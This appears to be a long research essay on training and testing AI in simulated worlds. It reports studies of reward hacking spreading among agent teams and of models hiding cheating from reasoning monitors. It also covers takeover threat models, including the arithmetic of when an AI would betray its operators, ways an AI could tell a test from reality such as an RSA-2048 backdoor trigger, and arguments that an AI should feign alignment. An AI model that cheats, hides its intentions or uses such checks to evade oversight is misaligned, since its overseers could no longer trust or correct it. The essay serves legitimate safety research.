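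Here J measures how unlikely the model is to give an answer, r is the answer's rating, and the sum covers the worse answers. The constant M sets how much higher J must be for a worse answer than for the best one, per point of difference in rating, and λ, which the researchers set to 0.2, is the weight given to the worse answers. If M is 0.5 and a bad answer is rated four points below the best, the penalty disappears only when J is at least 2 higher for the bad answer. The model therefore has to move furthest away from the answers that its simulated society rated lowest.

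Human judges rated the finished model's answers for alignment on a scale from 1 to 10. It scored 7.35 on ordinary questions, compared with 6.31 for a model that had only imitated the society's good answers. The gap was much larger when the prompt ended with a bad answer that might mislead the model, with scores of 8.23 and 3.49. Without the final stage, in which the model learned to correct bad answers, its score on these prompts fell to 6.59. Training a model on mistakes and their corrections thus seems to help it resist bad influences better than training it only on good answers.

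It's less clear how much the society contributed. Its members were OpenAI models far more capable than the one in training, and some had already been through alignment training, so the smaller model could have learned good behaviour from them without any society. Liu and colleagues report that interaction between agents with memories gave better results than copying from agents without memories. But the agents only exchanged opinions, and nothing they said had consequences for anyone. The simulation also encouraged them to make a good impression, as Cannell's selected designs might learn to impress their judges. And the simulation treated social norms as fixed, so the model could learn what its society approved of but not what to do when the society was wrong.

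### When the neighbours cheat

By 2026, AI agents routinely worked in teams, and much of the research on artificial societies concerned how those societies go wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' work.

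When the record held only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, but when it included a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw the cheat also cheated. These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model Vaid used in most of the experiments, but an accepted cheat also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a sentence explained that the system accepted any work that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when the record was empty and the sentence was missing.

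Vaid thinks the acceptance works as a form of permission, and several of the agents' explanations support this. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result fits this account, since permission changed what their model learned from cheating, even though the model still cheated. Agents may also cheat because a teammate's cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest work always fails. This probably plays a part, because many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

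Warnings from honest agents helped, but less once the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated when the warning came before the system had ruled on the cheat, and 82% did when it came after the system had accepted it. An accepted cheat may therefore do more damage to other agents' honesty than a warning can repair. Announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

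Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes an informal trial with a similar result. Mawer planted a cheat in a project with a note of approval, and in 200 runs Anthropic's coding agent never copied it, though it never removed it either. Training may explain why Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

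All of Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so the experiments show how the agents around them affect their behaviour, not how they change their values. The effect mostly faded when the surrounding agents changed. Of the agents who had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

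A simbox would be different because its agents keep learning throughout their lives. Copying a neighbour could become a habit, especially if it is rewarded. Vaid considers it an open problem whether an accepted cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set causes lasting misalignment.

Cheating has also spread outside Vaid's planted examples. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One of them found a way to get false proofs past the checker, and the platform automatically added them to a library that the others consulted for good technique. The group had soon "solved" all 34 of the remaining problems. Such cases don't show how much the bad example contributed. In 2026, a group of OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent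 Safety Incidents* points out that the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding which agents would see a cheat.

### What a pleasant world leaves out

A pleasant training world would avoid some of these dangers. If its graders had no flaws, agents wouldn't learn that cheating is rewarded, and if its inhabitants were honest, agents wouldn't pick up bad habits from them. These protections are worth having, because MacDiarmid and colleagues' model became worse in an environment that rewarded the wrong things, but they wouldn't by themselves teach an agent good values.

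A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a fraction α of an AI's tasks offer a chance to cheat. Cheating earns an extra reward g if nobody notices and costs c if somebody does, and the designers notice with probability d. An AI that takes every chance earns, on average per task,

α × [(1 − d) × g − d × c]

more than an honest one. In a world without temptation, α is zero, so the two earn the same, and reinforcement learning can no more favour the honest one than it could favour a coin-seeker in CoinRun.

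Adding temptations helps only if the designers catch enough of the cheating. If the penalty for getting caught is four times the reward for cheating successfully, they have to catch more than one in five attempts. Otherwise, the temptations teach the AI to cheat, as the flawed coding tasks did. Even good detection may only teach the AI to judge when it would be caught. Karnofsky gave the same warning about training against deception. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

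An AI's first response to a temptation then depends on what it has already learned or was built to want. In the blackmail tests, Anthropic's models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from human text. Cannell's agents would have no such text, only their original drive for knowledge and control, and a comfortable village would rarely test whether their concern for others was stronger than that drive.

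Pleasant worlds can also make kindness look advantageous. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately wrote documents in which concern for animals went together with efficiency and innovation, and never told the model that it ought to care. Their model may have learned to value compassion, or it may have learned that compassionate organisations do well. A test that scores the model's reasoning about animals can't fully separate the two, because the model doesn't have to give anything up. Similarly, if an AI shares its grain in a village where generous people always prosper, we can't fully tell whether it values generosity or expects to benefit.

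In the experiment on advice, the model learned from other people's temptations. This suggests a way to teach good conduct without rewarding an AI for resisting temptation or risking that it learns to give in. In a simulated village, designers might ask the AI to counsel a neighbour who has found a lost purse, and to explain its answer. The world would then need dishonesty, hardship and conflict, but the AI would not need to gain from any of them. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers put an instruction to stop at nothing before examples of good behaviour, and this reduced misconduct further. A model seems to learn more from an example of good conduct if something in the example encourages misconduct.

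Good advice is easy to give, though, and people who give it don't always follow it. An AI trained this way would still need a separate test of its own behaviour, such as the blackmail scenarios researchers used on Anthropic's model.

### From language models to more capable systems

All of these experiments used language models that had already been trained on a great deal of text about good and bad people, which probably explains why small changes had such wide effects. A few thousand stories can shift a model towards one character it learned from that text, and cheating can shift it towards another. An AI trained from scratch in a simbox would have to form such characters from its own experience. A theft might then teach it only about theft. That would make its mistakes less dangerous, but a single good example would also influence it less broadly.

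More capable models may also differ from present ones. Anthropic did most of its experiments on small and mid-sized models. It has used the methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it says it has no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. It also says the methods are not enough to prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought most current language models were fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

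One concern is that it is becoming harder to check why a model behaves well. The experiments on good examples suggest that a model's reasons matter more than its actions, and researchers judge those reasons largely from what it writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could learn to give the right explanation for sharing its grain without ever writing down its actual reasons. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Cannell's judges would also need these methods to read the thoughts of an agent that did most of its thinking without words.

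## Testing a training procedure across many simulated worlds

Kalai proposes that developers build a large number of simulated worlds, run the whole training procedure from scratch in each, and count the worlds in which it fails. They would judge the procedure by these results, without having to work out why a model behaved well.

### One procedure, many worlds

In his 2025 talk, Kalai compared a training procedure to DNA. The same code produces a different model in each world, perhaps a language model in one and a chess player in another. Each world needs its own synthetic training data and simulated people, because the procedure has to do everything there that it would do in reality. A village world would need a library for the model to learn from, villagers to give it work, and perhaps a bandit who wants to misuse it.

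Each world also has a program that checks whether the procedure failed, which might mean that the model took control of the village, treated one family unfairly, or helped the bandit kill everyone. Kalai sees this as a way to make principles precise. Companies already give their models written principles, but a developer can't tell what to measure from "don't kill everyone" alone. In a simulation, the developer can run the procedure and check whether everyone died.

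Kalai said the idea was loosely based on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research. He didn't name the paper, but it is probably *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (2020), by Garg, Kalai and colleagues, which dblp lists under an April 2021 conference. The paper studies how a program trained on data from several places can work in a new one, as someone who learned to drive in California can drive in other states. It assumes that the old and new places all come from the same distribution.

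In the paper's experiment, programs learned to tell professors' web pages from students' pages at four universities, and the researchers tested them on pages from 100 others. One of the words that best identified a student was "19", because the researchers' files included download times and some universities' student pages had been downloaded at 7 p.m. (19:00). Garg and colleagues penalised words whose usefulness varied between universities, and their programs generally did better on the new universities' pages. Kalai's proposal applies the same idea to whole worlds.

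### How many worlds it takes

Suppose that a procedure fails in a share e of all the worlds the developers' method could generate. If they draw n worlds independently, the procedure passes all of them with probability (1 − e)^n. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, they need this probability to be at most 5% when e is 1%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 worlds without a failure. Kalai mentioned a theorem but gave no figures, so the ones below are only an illustration.

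| Failure rate to rule out | Worlds needed, 95% confidence | Worlds needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many worlds, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million worlds. Developers who decided in advance to tolerate a single failure would need 473 worlds instead of 299 to rule out a rate of 1%.

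The 95% means that a procedure with a 1% failure rate would pass only about one time in 20, not that a procedure that has passed is 95% likely to be safe. Suppose that 90 out of 100 candidate procedures fail in 1% of worlds and the other ten never fail. If each were tested in 299 worlds, all ten good procedures would pass, along with four or five of the bad ones, so nearly a third of the approved procedures would be bad.

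Developers who see a failure will also change the procedure and try again. If they test 20 versions in 299 new worlds each, and every version fails in 1% of worlds, the chance that at least one version passes without a failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% would take 594 worlds per version. Reusing the old worlds would be worse, because the developers would have adjusted the procedure to suit those worlds.

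Kalai said in the talk that he had no paper on the proposal. His slides for *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a conference tutorial that December, only list simulation among the tools for evaluating future AI. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) offers the closest later theory, but it tests a finished model rather than a training procedure, and it samples requirements instead of worlds. Each requirement has its own situations, measure of mistakes and pass mark.

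Their theory also allows for unreliable checks. If each check has an even chance of catching a serious violation, ruling out a 1% rate of such violations with 95% confidence takes 600 requirements. If "serious" means missing the pass mark by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, each requirement takes 35 examples, or 21,000 in all. That is feasible because the model only has to respond to each example. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) likewise scores a fixed policy over many generated worlds, whereas Kalai's version requires training a new model for each draw.

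### Drawing worlds that represent reality

The calculation covers only further worlds drawn in the same way, and the real world was not drawn from a developer's generator. Kalai admits that developers would have to look for a distribution that could plausibly have produced the real world.

Suppose reality is drawn from a different distribution, in which no kind of world is more than K times as common as it is among the developers' worlds. The chance of failure in reality is then at most K × e. If half of the developers' worlds contain computers and the two distributions are otherwise alike, K is 2, and a failure rate of 1% in the tests could mean 2% in reality. If only one world in 100 contains computers, K is 100 and the same 1% gives no useful bound, because the procedure could be failing in every world with computers. If none of the worlds contain computers, as in a simbox, testing more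 of them will not reveal failures that occur only in worlds with computers. Garg and colleagues accept a similar limit, noting that nobody should expect a program to recognise a yield sign if it was never shown anything like one.

The developers' worlds therefore have to include whatever matters in reality, and include it often enough. *PAWBench* (2026), a test of models that generate video, similarly distinguishes producing every possible outcome from producing the outcomes in the right proportions. Exact proportions matter less here, because developers can deliberately make dangerous conditions common, as long as they know which conditions are dangerous.

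If the same people build all the worlds with the same tools, every world may miss the same problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something in the developers' method hides a procedure's failures in every world. If the failures are not hidden, the procedure fails in 1% of worlds and has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 tested. Its overall chance of passing is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%. Adding a million worlds from the same source would still leave a 10% chance of missing the problem. Having a second team build worlds with different tools would probably help more than adding worlds from the first.

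Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI agent write the requirements, but warn that it could share blind spots with the model under test, and that it could write many near-duplicates that leave important aspects of the task untested. An agent that studied the model's failures might write better tests, but the tests would no longer come from a fixed distribution, so the guarantee would not apply without further analysis.

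Choices that seem trivial can create blind spots. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), two agents running on GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The researchers ran the game 30 times with the agents' characters described in a plain format and 30 times with a more descriptive one. The agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain format and 23.0% with the descriptive one. Someone who ran only the plain version would have seen 30 similar results and no sign that they depended on the format. In Kalai's scheme, those 30 runs should count as little more than one world.

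### Failures that nobody wrote down

A procedure passes if the checking programs report no failure. If they count only deaths, an AI could pass by keeping the villagers fed while making them dependent on it. Kalai also suggests comparing a world that has the AI with the same world without it. This could catch harms that nobody had listed, but only if those harms changed something the developers measured, and did so before the simulation ended. Simulated societies vary from run to run, so the developers would need several runs of each version to tell the AI's effect from chance.

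The checks can also be too strict, as Kalai notes. If the checks reported a failure in one world in 50 whatever the procedure did, even a perfect procedure would have about a 0.2% chance of passing all 299 worlds. The developers would have to investigate each failure and decide whether to excuse it, and they would be tempted to excuse too many.

Developers can at least measure how much their checks miss. *calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, proposes training models to have known faults, such as flattery or subtle power-seeking, and counting how many a set of tests catches. In Kalai's scheme, developers could plant faults in the training procedure itself. If their checks caught only a tenth of the resulting failures, developers would need 2,995 worlds instead of 299 to rule out a true failure rate of 1%. However, they could only plant faults that somebody had already thought of.

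Even simpler checks lack such measurements. Anthropic reviews its training environments for incentives to seek power, but according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), it has not quantified how well these checks work, and they missed some problematic environments before training.

### What each sample costs

If training a leading system costs $300 million, running the procedure in 299 worlds would cost about $90 billion, and in 2,995 worlds about $900 billion. Each world also needs its own training text. The "Bitter Lesson" post estimates that writing a full training set with AI would cost $38 billion, so 299 sets would cost more than $11 trillion. Kalai calls his proposal expensive and says making it practical will require work on efficiency. Developers would also have to agree to use it.

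Researchers already struggle to repeat training runs on a much smaller scale. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines training on alignment material between pre-training and post-training. The researchers ran most versions of their experiments only once because more runs would have taken too much time and computing power.

Very small models take little enough compute to be trained in many simulated worlds. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes training models from scratch in MedSafetyWorld, an invented world with an exact definition of safety. The researchers found that giving a model only safe data was not enough to make it safe. Each model had about 135 million parameters and learned from about 2.5 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The 10²⁵ operations Cannell allows for a single simbox run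 would be enough for about five million such runs. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes pre-training and aligning models in two synthetic worlds. One had ten subject areas, two of which the researchers kept out of training and used only for testing. Both projects ran a whole training procedure inside an invented world, but they used too few worlds to estimate how often the procedure would fail across many.

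Such small models may reveal little about large ones. Talkie, itself small by current standards, has nearly 100 times as many parameters as the models in MedSafetyWorld. Models that small couldn't plan a takeover, so seeing no attempt in 299 worlds would be very weak evidence about a model that could. Developers could run the procedure at several sizes and look for a trend, but they would miss any failure that begins only when a model is capable enough to pass the checks by deception.

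Developers also tend to change a procedure as they scale it up, and these changes can themselves affect the trained system's behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can influence their own future inputs. A service that recommends articles, for example, can change its readers' tastes or drive some readers away. Krueger and colleagues showed that adding meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another, can reveal a hidden incentive to influence future inputs. A procedure that has passed tests in 299 worlds would therefore need testing again after such a change.

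Testing only in small worlds can similarly miss failures that appear in larger ones. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) offers a way to predict what changes when a simulated population grows. Researchers list the ways a social mechanism can affect an agent's decision, work out how often each will do so in a larger population, and measure how strongly agents respond. Gossip, for example, may reach everyone in a village of 300 but few people in a city. If a training procedure produces AIs that behave well only because their neighbours gossip, it could pass tests in many simulated villages but fail in a city.

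### One detailed replica or many rough worlds

Kalai argues against spending the whole budget on one very accurate simulation of the real world. He says that if developers get it wrong, they have no guarantee at all, whereas a wide range of rough worlds may still expose a problem. He compares using many worlds to trying something on many other people, or even on animals, to find out whether it would work for him.

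*Memphis* (2026) shows how an error in a replica can escape notice. The researchers turned a model's attempt at a real task into a simulation, which they revised over 18 rounds. In most rounds, a separate AI model checked the records of each trial for places where the simulator or the grader had distorted the result. Even so, the simulated wiring technicians kept all 20 of their promised times, while real technicians were sometimes late. These checks could not detect the error because each simulated technician followed its written entry exactly, and the entries were wrong.

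If the researchers had built many versions and varied the technicians' punctuality, some versions would have had late technicians even if nobody knew how often real ones were late. This kind of variation can quickly expose a model's reliance on quirks of its world. Suppose a model behaves well only because of a quirk missing from one world in ten. The chance that d worlds all have the quirk is 0.9^d, which falls below 5% at 29 worlds. The number of worlds needed grows slowly with the number of possible quirks. With 1,000 quirks, each missing from one world in ten, 94 worlds would be enough for a 95% chance that every quirk is missing from at least one of them. Garg and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a program can discard misleading clues after seeing a fairly small number of places. Varying the worlds doesn't help with a quirk that they all share.

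A replica is better when the danger depends on some detail that rough worlds leave out, such as how a particular bank's network grants access. Developers can also check a replica against reality, as Memphis's developers could with their technicians. They could combine the approaches by building replicas of the few settings they can measure, varying the details they are unsure of, and using rough worlds for everything else. A world in which an AI has taken power would have to be a rough one, because there is no real example to measure.

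## Nested simulations meant to keep an AI unsure what is real

A simulated world usually stops being a useful test once the AI realises it is simulated. That discovery might still help restrain the AI if it left the AI unable to trust that any later world was real. Developers would train the AI in a small simulation, let it discover that the world was simulated, and move it to a larger one. After several rounds, they would release it into the real world and hope it suspected another test. It would then hold back from seizing power if given the chance, because the humans in front of it might be simulated and its real makers might be watching.

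Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they have heard this plan from AI researchers, including senior people at AI companies. They think it would fail. The plan is attractive because it seems to answer Karnofsky's King Lear problem. An AI that doubts whether it has left the laboratory also doubts whether it has taken control of anything.

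### When doubt is enough

Suppose that betraying its operators gains the AI an amount G if the world is real and costs it an amount L if the world is a test. If the AI thinks it is in a test with probability p, the average result of betrayal is

(1 − p) × G − p × L,

so it does better to hold back whenever p is greater than G / (G + L).

An AI that wants to make paperclips, the stock example of a goal with no human purpose, might score being shut down at 0, making some paperclips under human control at 10, and taking over the world's factories at 100. Compared with staying under human control, a takeover gains it 90 points in reality, but an attempt in a test gets it shut down and loses it 10. The AI breaks even on average if it is 90% sure that it is in a test (90 / (90 + 10)). If it is 95% sure, attempting a takeover loses it 5 points on average, and if it is 80% sure, the attempt gains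 it 10.

The result depends heavily on what the AI wants. If a few factories nearly satisfied it, so that it scored a takeover at only 12, a 17% suspicion that it was in a test would stop it. If a takeover would gain it a million points, it would hold back only if it were more than 99.999% sure. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) compares belief in a simulation to an off-switch that the AI cannot stop anyone from pressing, but notes that a system with insatiable goals might still gamble on the world being real.

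L also depends on what the AI expects after the test. An AI that wants real paperclips may not value simulated ones, in which case being shut down inside a simulation would deprive it only of its chance of release. If it expects never to be released, L is zero, and no amount of doubt about whether it is in a simulation will restrain it. The developers therefore have to make release a believable reward for good behaviour.

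The rule also assumes that the AI weighs outcomes by their probability and expects its testers to punish betrayal. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe enough to use, calls this an incentive argument. Developers relying on one need to catch a misbehaving AI often enough to deter it, given its probable motives, but not nearly every time. The guide rates such arguments as weak to moderate at best, partly because they depend on guesses about those motives. It also predicts that a sufficiently superhuman AI could get around the incentives.

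### Where the doubt would come from

An AI that has been through nine simulations has some reason to expect a tenth. If all of the first n worlds were tests, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that the next one is also a test. After nine tests, that is 10/11, or about 91%, which is just high enough to restrain the paperclip maker.

The formula treats the worlds as interchangeable, but the AI can examine the one it is in. After nine tests, the odds are 10 to 1 that the next world is also a test, and the AI holds back from betraying its operators as long as the odds stay above 9 to 1. If it notices something that is only 1.2 times as likely in reality as in a test, the odds fall to about 8.3 to 1 and it betrays its operators. For the AI to hold back even after a clue that is 1,000 times as likely in reality, the developers would need about 9,000 earlier simulations.

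Developers could instead run many identical copies of the AI, most of them in tests. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines that Dr Evil, in his base on the moon, learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him. Elga argues that Dr Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original. By the same principle, if ten copies of an AI were in tests and one was in reality, and none could tell which it was, each should put the probability that it is in a test at 10/11.

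Weatherson replies in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who merely cannot tell two situations apart may have no odds to give, unlike someone rolling a fair die. An AI that agreed with Weatherson might therefore have no single value of p to compare with the threshold, and the rule could not be used to predict what it would do. Even on Elga's view, the copies have to be indistinguishable from the inside, so the plan still depends on whether an AI can recognise reality.

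### How an AI could recognise reality

Present models can often already tell when someone is testing them. Soares asks people to imagine being in the position of a much cleverer system. If slow, rather dim aliens had a copy of your mind and put it through one simulation after another, you would probably find ways to tell when you had finally got out.

The first clue to whether a world is real is its size. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that reality is large enough to explain where the AI came from, since it contains chip factories, programmers, and the long evolution that produced the programmers. Reality also contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, whereas most simulated worlds take less computing power to run than the AI inside them.

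An AI could test whether its world is simulated by asking for a very large computation and checking the answer. The developers could hide their lack of computing power by pausing the AI while they worked out the answer. If a simulated data centre claimed to have a million chips and the developers had a thousand, an hour's work there would take them about six weeks, and the AI would not notice the gap. But the AI could then ask for a computation a thousand times larger with almost no effort, and the developers would need more computing power or time to answer each larger request.

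The second clue is how the world reacts to superhuman actions. If the AI makes a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion trades by ordinary people and firms may follow within a day. The developers could easily invent a billion trades, but it would be much harder to work out which trades a whole economy of people would make in response to a move no human would have thought of.

The third clue is the simplicity of physical law. The program for the game Minecraft has to define sheep, doors and planks, because nothing more basic in the game produces them. An AI that found itself there could infer that someone outside already had sheep and doors. In reality, both exist even though the laws of physics don't contain separate definitions for them. Reality would be the first world the AI had seen that looked complete in itself, rather than like a game with an AI added to it.

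An AI may also be able to tell that it has been deployed because its work is repetitive. A company usually gives an AI one narrow job, with the same instructions every day, while its training was probably far more varied. Developers could make a test equally repetitive, but only if they knew that it mattered.

### Faking the checks

Soares leaves open the possibility that someone could deceive a superintelligence about this. Operators with access to its mind could let it start a check and then write into its memory that the check had succeeded. He uses factoring to show how the AI might respond.

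Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easier than starting with 3,233 and finding 53 and 61. A computer can quickly multiply numbers hundreds of digits long, but factoring numbers that size by the standard methods can take an enormous amount of computation. An AI that suspects the giant data centres in its world are fake can give them such a number to factor, then multiply the factors together to check the answer. If the simulation's operators lack the computing power to find the factors, they can only make the AI believe that it has received and checked them.

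The AI can then make other things depend on the factors. In RSA encryption, anyone can scramble a message with the large number, but unscrambling it takes the factors. If the AI scrambles its notes this way, it can read them later if the factors are real, but will get nonsense if it only has a false memory of them. To maintain a single lie about computing power, the operators then have to interfere with the AI's thoughts every time it reads a note or acts on what it read.

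For the test to work, the AI would have to choose large numbers itself, at random, because the operators could supply a number made from two factors they already knew. The test would also show little if the operators had a fast factoring method that the AI did not know.

A commenter on *The Reverse Basilisk*, a forum post by Dunning K., describes another version and attributes it to the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. A deceptive AI could behave well until the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, appeared in its input. Developers could not include those factors in a test unless they were able to factor the number. The AI would need no computing power of its own and would only have to wait, so it could pass every test its developers were able to build.

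Soares concludes that operators could fake every check only if they understood the AI's mind well enough to build a trustworthy AI instead, which they would not need to fool. They would also have to let the AI know that they tamper with its mind, because knowing this keeps it in doubt. That knowledge also gives the AI a reason to protect its thoughts from them.

His conclusion is convincing for a mind that keeps inventing new checks, but less clearly true of one whose belief about being tested is stored in one place, where developers could find it and hold it fixed. The same reader of *The Reverse Basilisk* suggested something similar, using tools that read an AI's beliefs from its network, but thought such tools were still far off. Developers might be able to hold the belief fixed without knowing how to give an AI good values. But the AI would keep collecting evidence against the belief,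 and developers would have to stop it from noticing the conflict.

### Agents that cannot ask the question or cannot run the checks

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell thinks that the inhabitants of a simbox would be even less able than we are to discover that they live in a simulation. They would have no words for computation or simulation, so they could not ask whether their world was simulated. Their senses and thoughts would also have developed to fit that world. He writes that an agent raised in a cartoon could see only a cartoon reality, and would find our world as hard to accept as we would find one with four dimensions of space.

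This argument does not help the nested plan, because the two plans require the AI to hold opposite beliefs. Cannell wants his agents to think there is about zero chance that they are in a test, so that they act as they would in reality. The nested plan requires the AI to think the chance is high, and an AI cannot suspect a simulation without the concept of one. Cannell would not even try to fool an AI that had read much of the internet, because he expects that it would be hard to contain and that its awareness of the simulation would spoil the test.

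But an agent may not need the concept of computation to suspect that someone is judging it. Cannell worries about religion because a villager who believes in a god that punishes theft can reason exactly as the paperclip maker does.

Language models are different because they have the concept from the start. *An Uncanny Prison*, a forum post, argues that it should be extremely easy to put a machine in a simulation without its noticing, because a machine receives only signals and someone can reroute them. One commenter replied that an AI built around a language model knows an enormous amount about what the real world should look like, and that developers could not realistically remove this knowledge. Another thought that a text-only world could still be accurate enough if developers ran the AI in short steps and added noise to its internal activity when it became too clever to fool.

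An AI may know how to test whether its world is simulated but lack the means to run the test. A commenter on *The Reverse Basilisk* imagines a simulation that is correct up to some very distant digit of pi. Even a brilliant inhabitant would need the time and computing power to calculate that many digits before finding the flaw. A model that handles one customer's request, with no tools and only a page of text to go on, can run hardly any checks. Doubt about what is real could therefore work quite well on such a model, but the model also has little power to abuse.

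The arguments conflict most over an AI that has just become able to take over. Soares assumes that such an AI can run large experiments and notice subtle inconsistencies, and that its abilities will keep growing. If it can't yet do this, it may be unsure for a while whether its world is real. It would then hold back, but only until it could check, because a takeover that is possible today may still be possible next month. The doubt would give its developers some extra time, but it would protect them for longer only if waiting put the AI at a disadvantage or if the AI made a binding commitment in the meantime.

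### Simulators beyond our world

All the clues so far distinguish reality from a simulation that today's developers could build. They are much less useful for detecting a simulation run by a far more advanced civilisation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Nick Bostrom (2025) restates his argument that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors, civilisations that can run many such simulations almost never do, or we are almost certainly in one. If the first two are false, simulated people with experiences like ours greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Bostrom gives the third possibility a "substantial probability" but no number.

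Bostrom notes that such a simulation only has to look real to those inside, so it need not include every atom, and the simulators could fill in details when somebody looked. They could also edit the memory of anyone who noticed a mistake. Our own brains usually keep us from realising that we are dreaming, however strange the dream. Simple physical laws would not settle whether a world is simulated, since a simulator could choose any laws. In *Illusory world skepticism*, Schneider considers the objection that our physics seems too complicated for anyone to have bothered simulating it, and answers that a deceptive architect might choose complicated laws to fool the inhabitants.

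*The Reverse Basilisk* uses this possibility in an argument addressed directly to an AI. (The title alludes to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it.) Dunning K. tells the AI that it already knows it has lived in at least one simulation, and that the humans who release it may be simulated too, however convincing their world. Dunning K. concludes that the AI should pretend to be aligned forever and pursue its own goal of making cupcakes only as far as it can without getting shut down. The argument doesn't require developers to build a perfect simulation, because the AI is supposed to persuade itself.

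One commenter objected that anyone clever enough to fool a superintelligence would not need to test it, because they could learn whatever they wanted by studying its program without running it. The AI would realise this and conclude that nobody was testing it. Others answered that predicting a mind may be harder than faking a world, even for a very advanced civilisation. This seems a fair reply, since nobody knows how those two problems compare at that level. Another commenter imagined the AI finding that its own code was a horrible mess and concluding that whoever wrote it could not have faked everything else.

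### Why simulators would reward kindness

Even if an AI thinks it is probably in a simulation, it has to guess what the simulators want. *If Anyone Builds It* says there is no particular reason for the simulators to favour AIs that treat humans well. They might equally want to see how efficiently the AI pursues its own goal, or be upset if it let the humans live. Bostrom thinks that people who are in a simulation should do roughly what they would do anyway. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that they should live more for the present, try to be entertaining, and care less about others.

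In the decision rule, this uncertainty reduces L. Suppose the paperclip maker is 95% sure that it is in a simulation but thinks that only half of simulators would shut it down for a takeover, while the others would do nothing. Its average loss in a simulation falls from 10 to 5. The expected value of betrayal is then 0.05 × 90 − 0.95 × 5, or −0.25, which is only just low enough to deter it. If it thinks only four in ten would shut it down, betrayal has a positive expected value.

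Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, gives a reason to expect kind simulators. A human civilisation that built an aligned superintelligence and spread across the stars could simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. If an AI took over in one of these simulations and left the humans alive and free, the civilisation would give it ten real planets. If it harmed them, it would get at best a computer to run on. An AI that took over in our world could not rule out that it was in such a simulation. By sparing the Earth, it would give up one planet if the world is real and gain ten if the world is simulated, so sparing the Earth is the better bet if the probability of being in a simulation is above 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

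Matolcsi accepts Soares's point that people today could not build a convincing simulation, and leaves that work to descendants with vastly more resources. To pass, the AI must also alter its own code so that it can never harm the humans, and it fails if it starts running checks first or waits until it is clever enough to see through the simulation. This requirement deals with the problem that an AI's doubt lasts only until it can investigate, if the AI agrees to commit itself while it still cannot tell whether it is in a simulation.

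Sparing the Earth could mean giving up more than one planet, because it could delay the AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi argues that this is only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, or at most one part in 100 million if rival aliens are also expanding, so a successful civilisation could give more than that in return.

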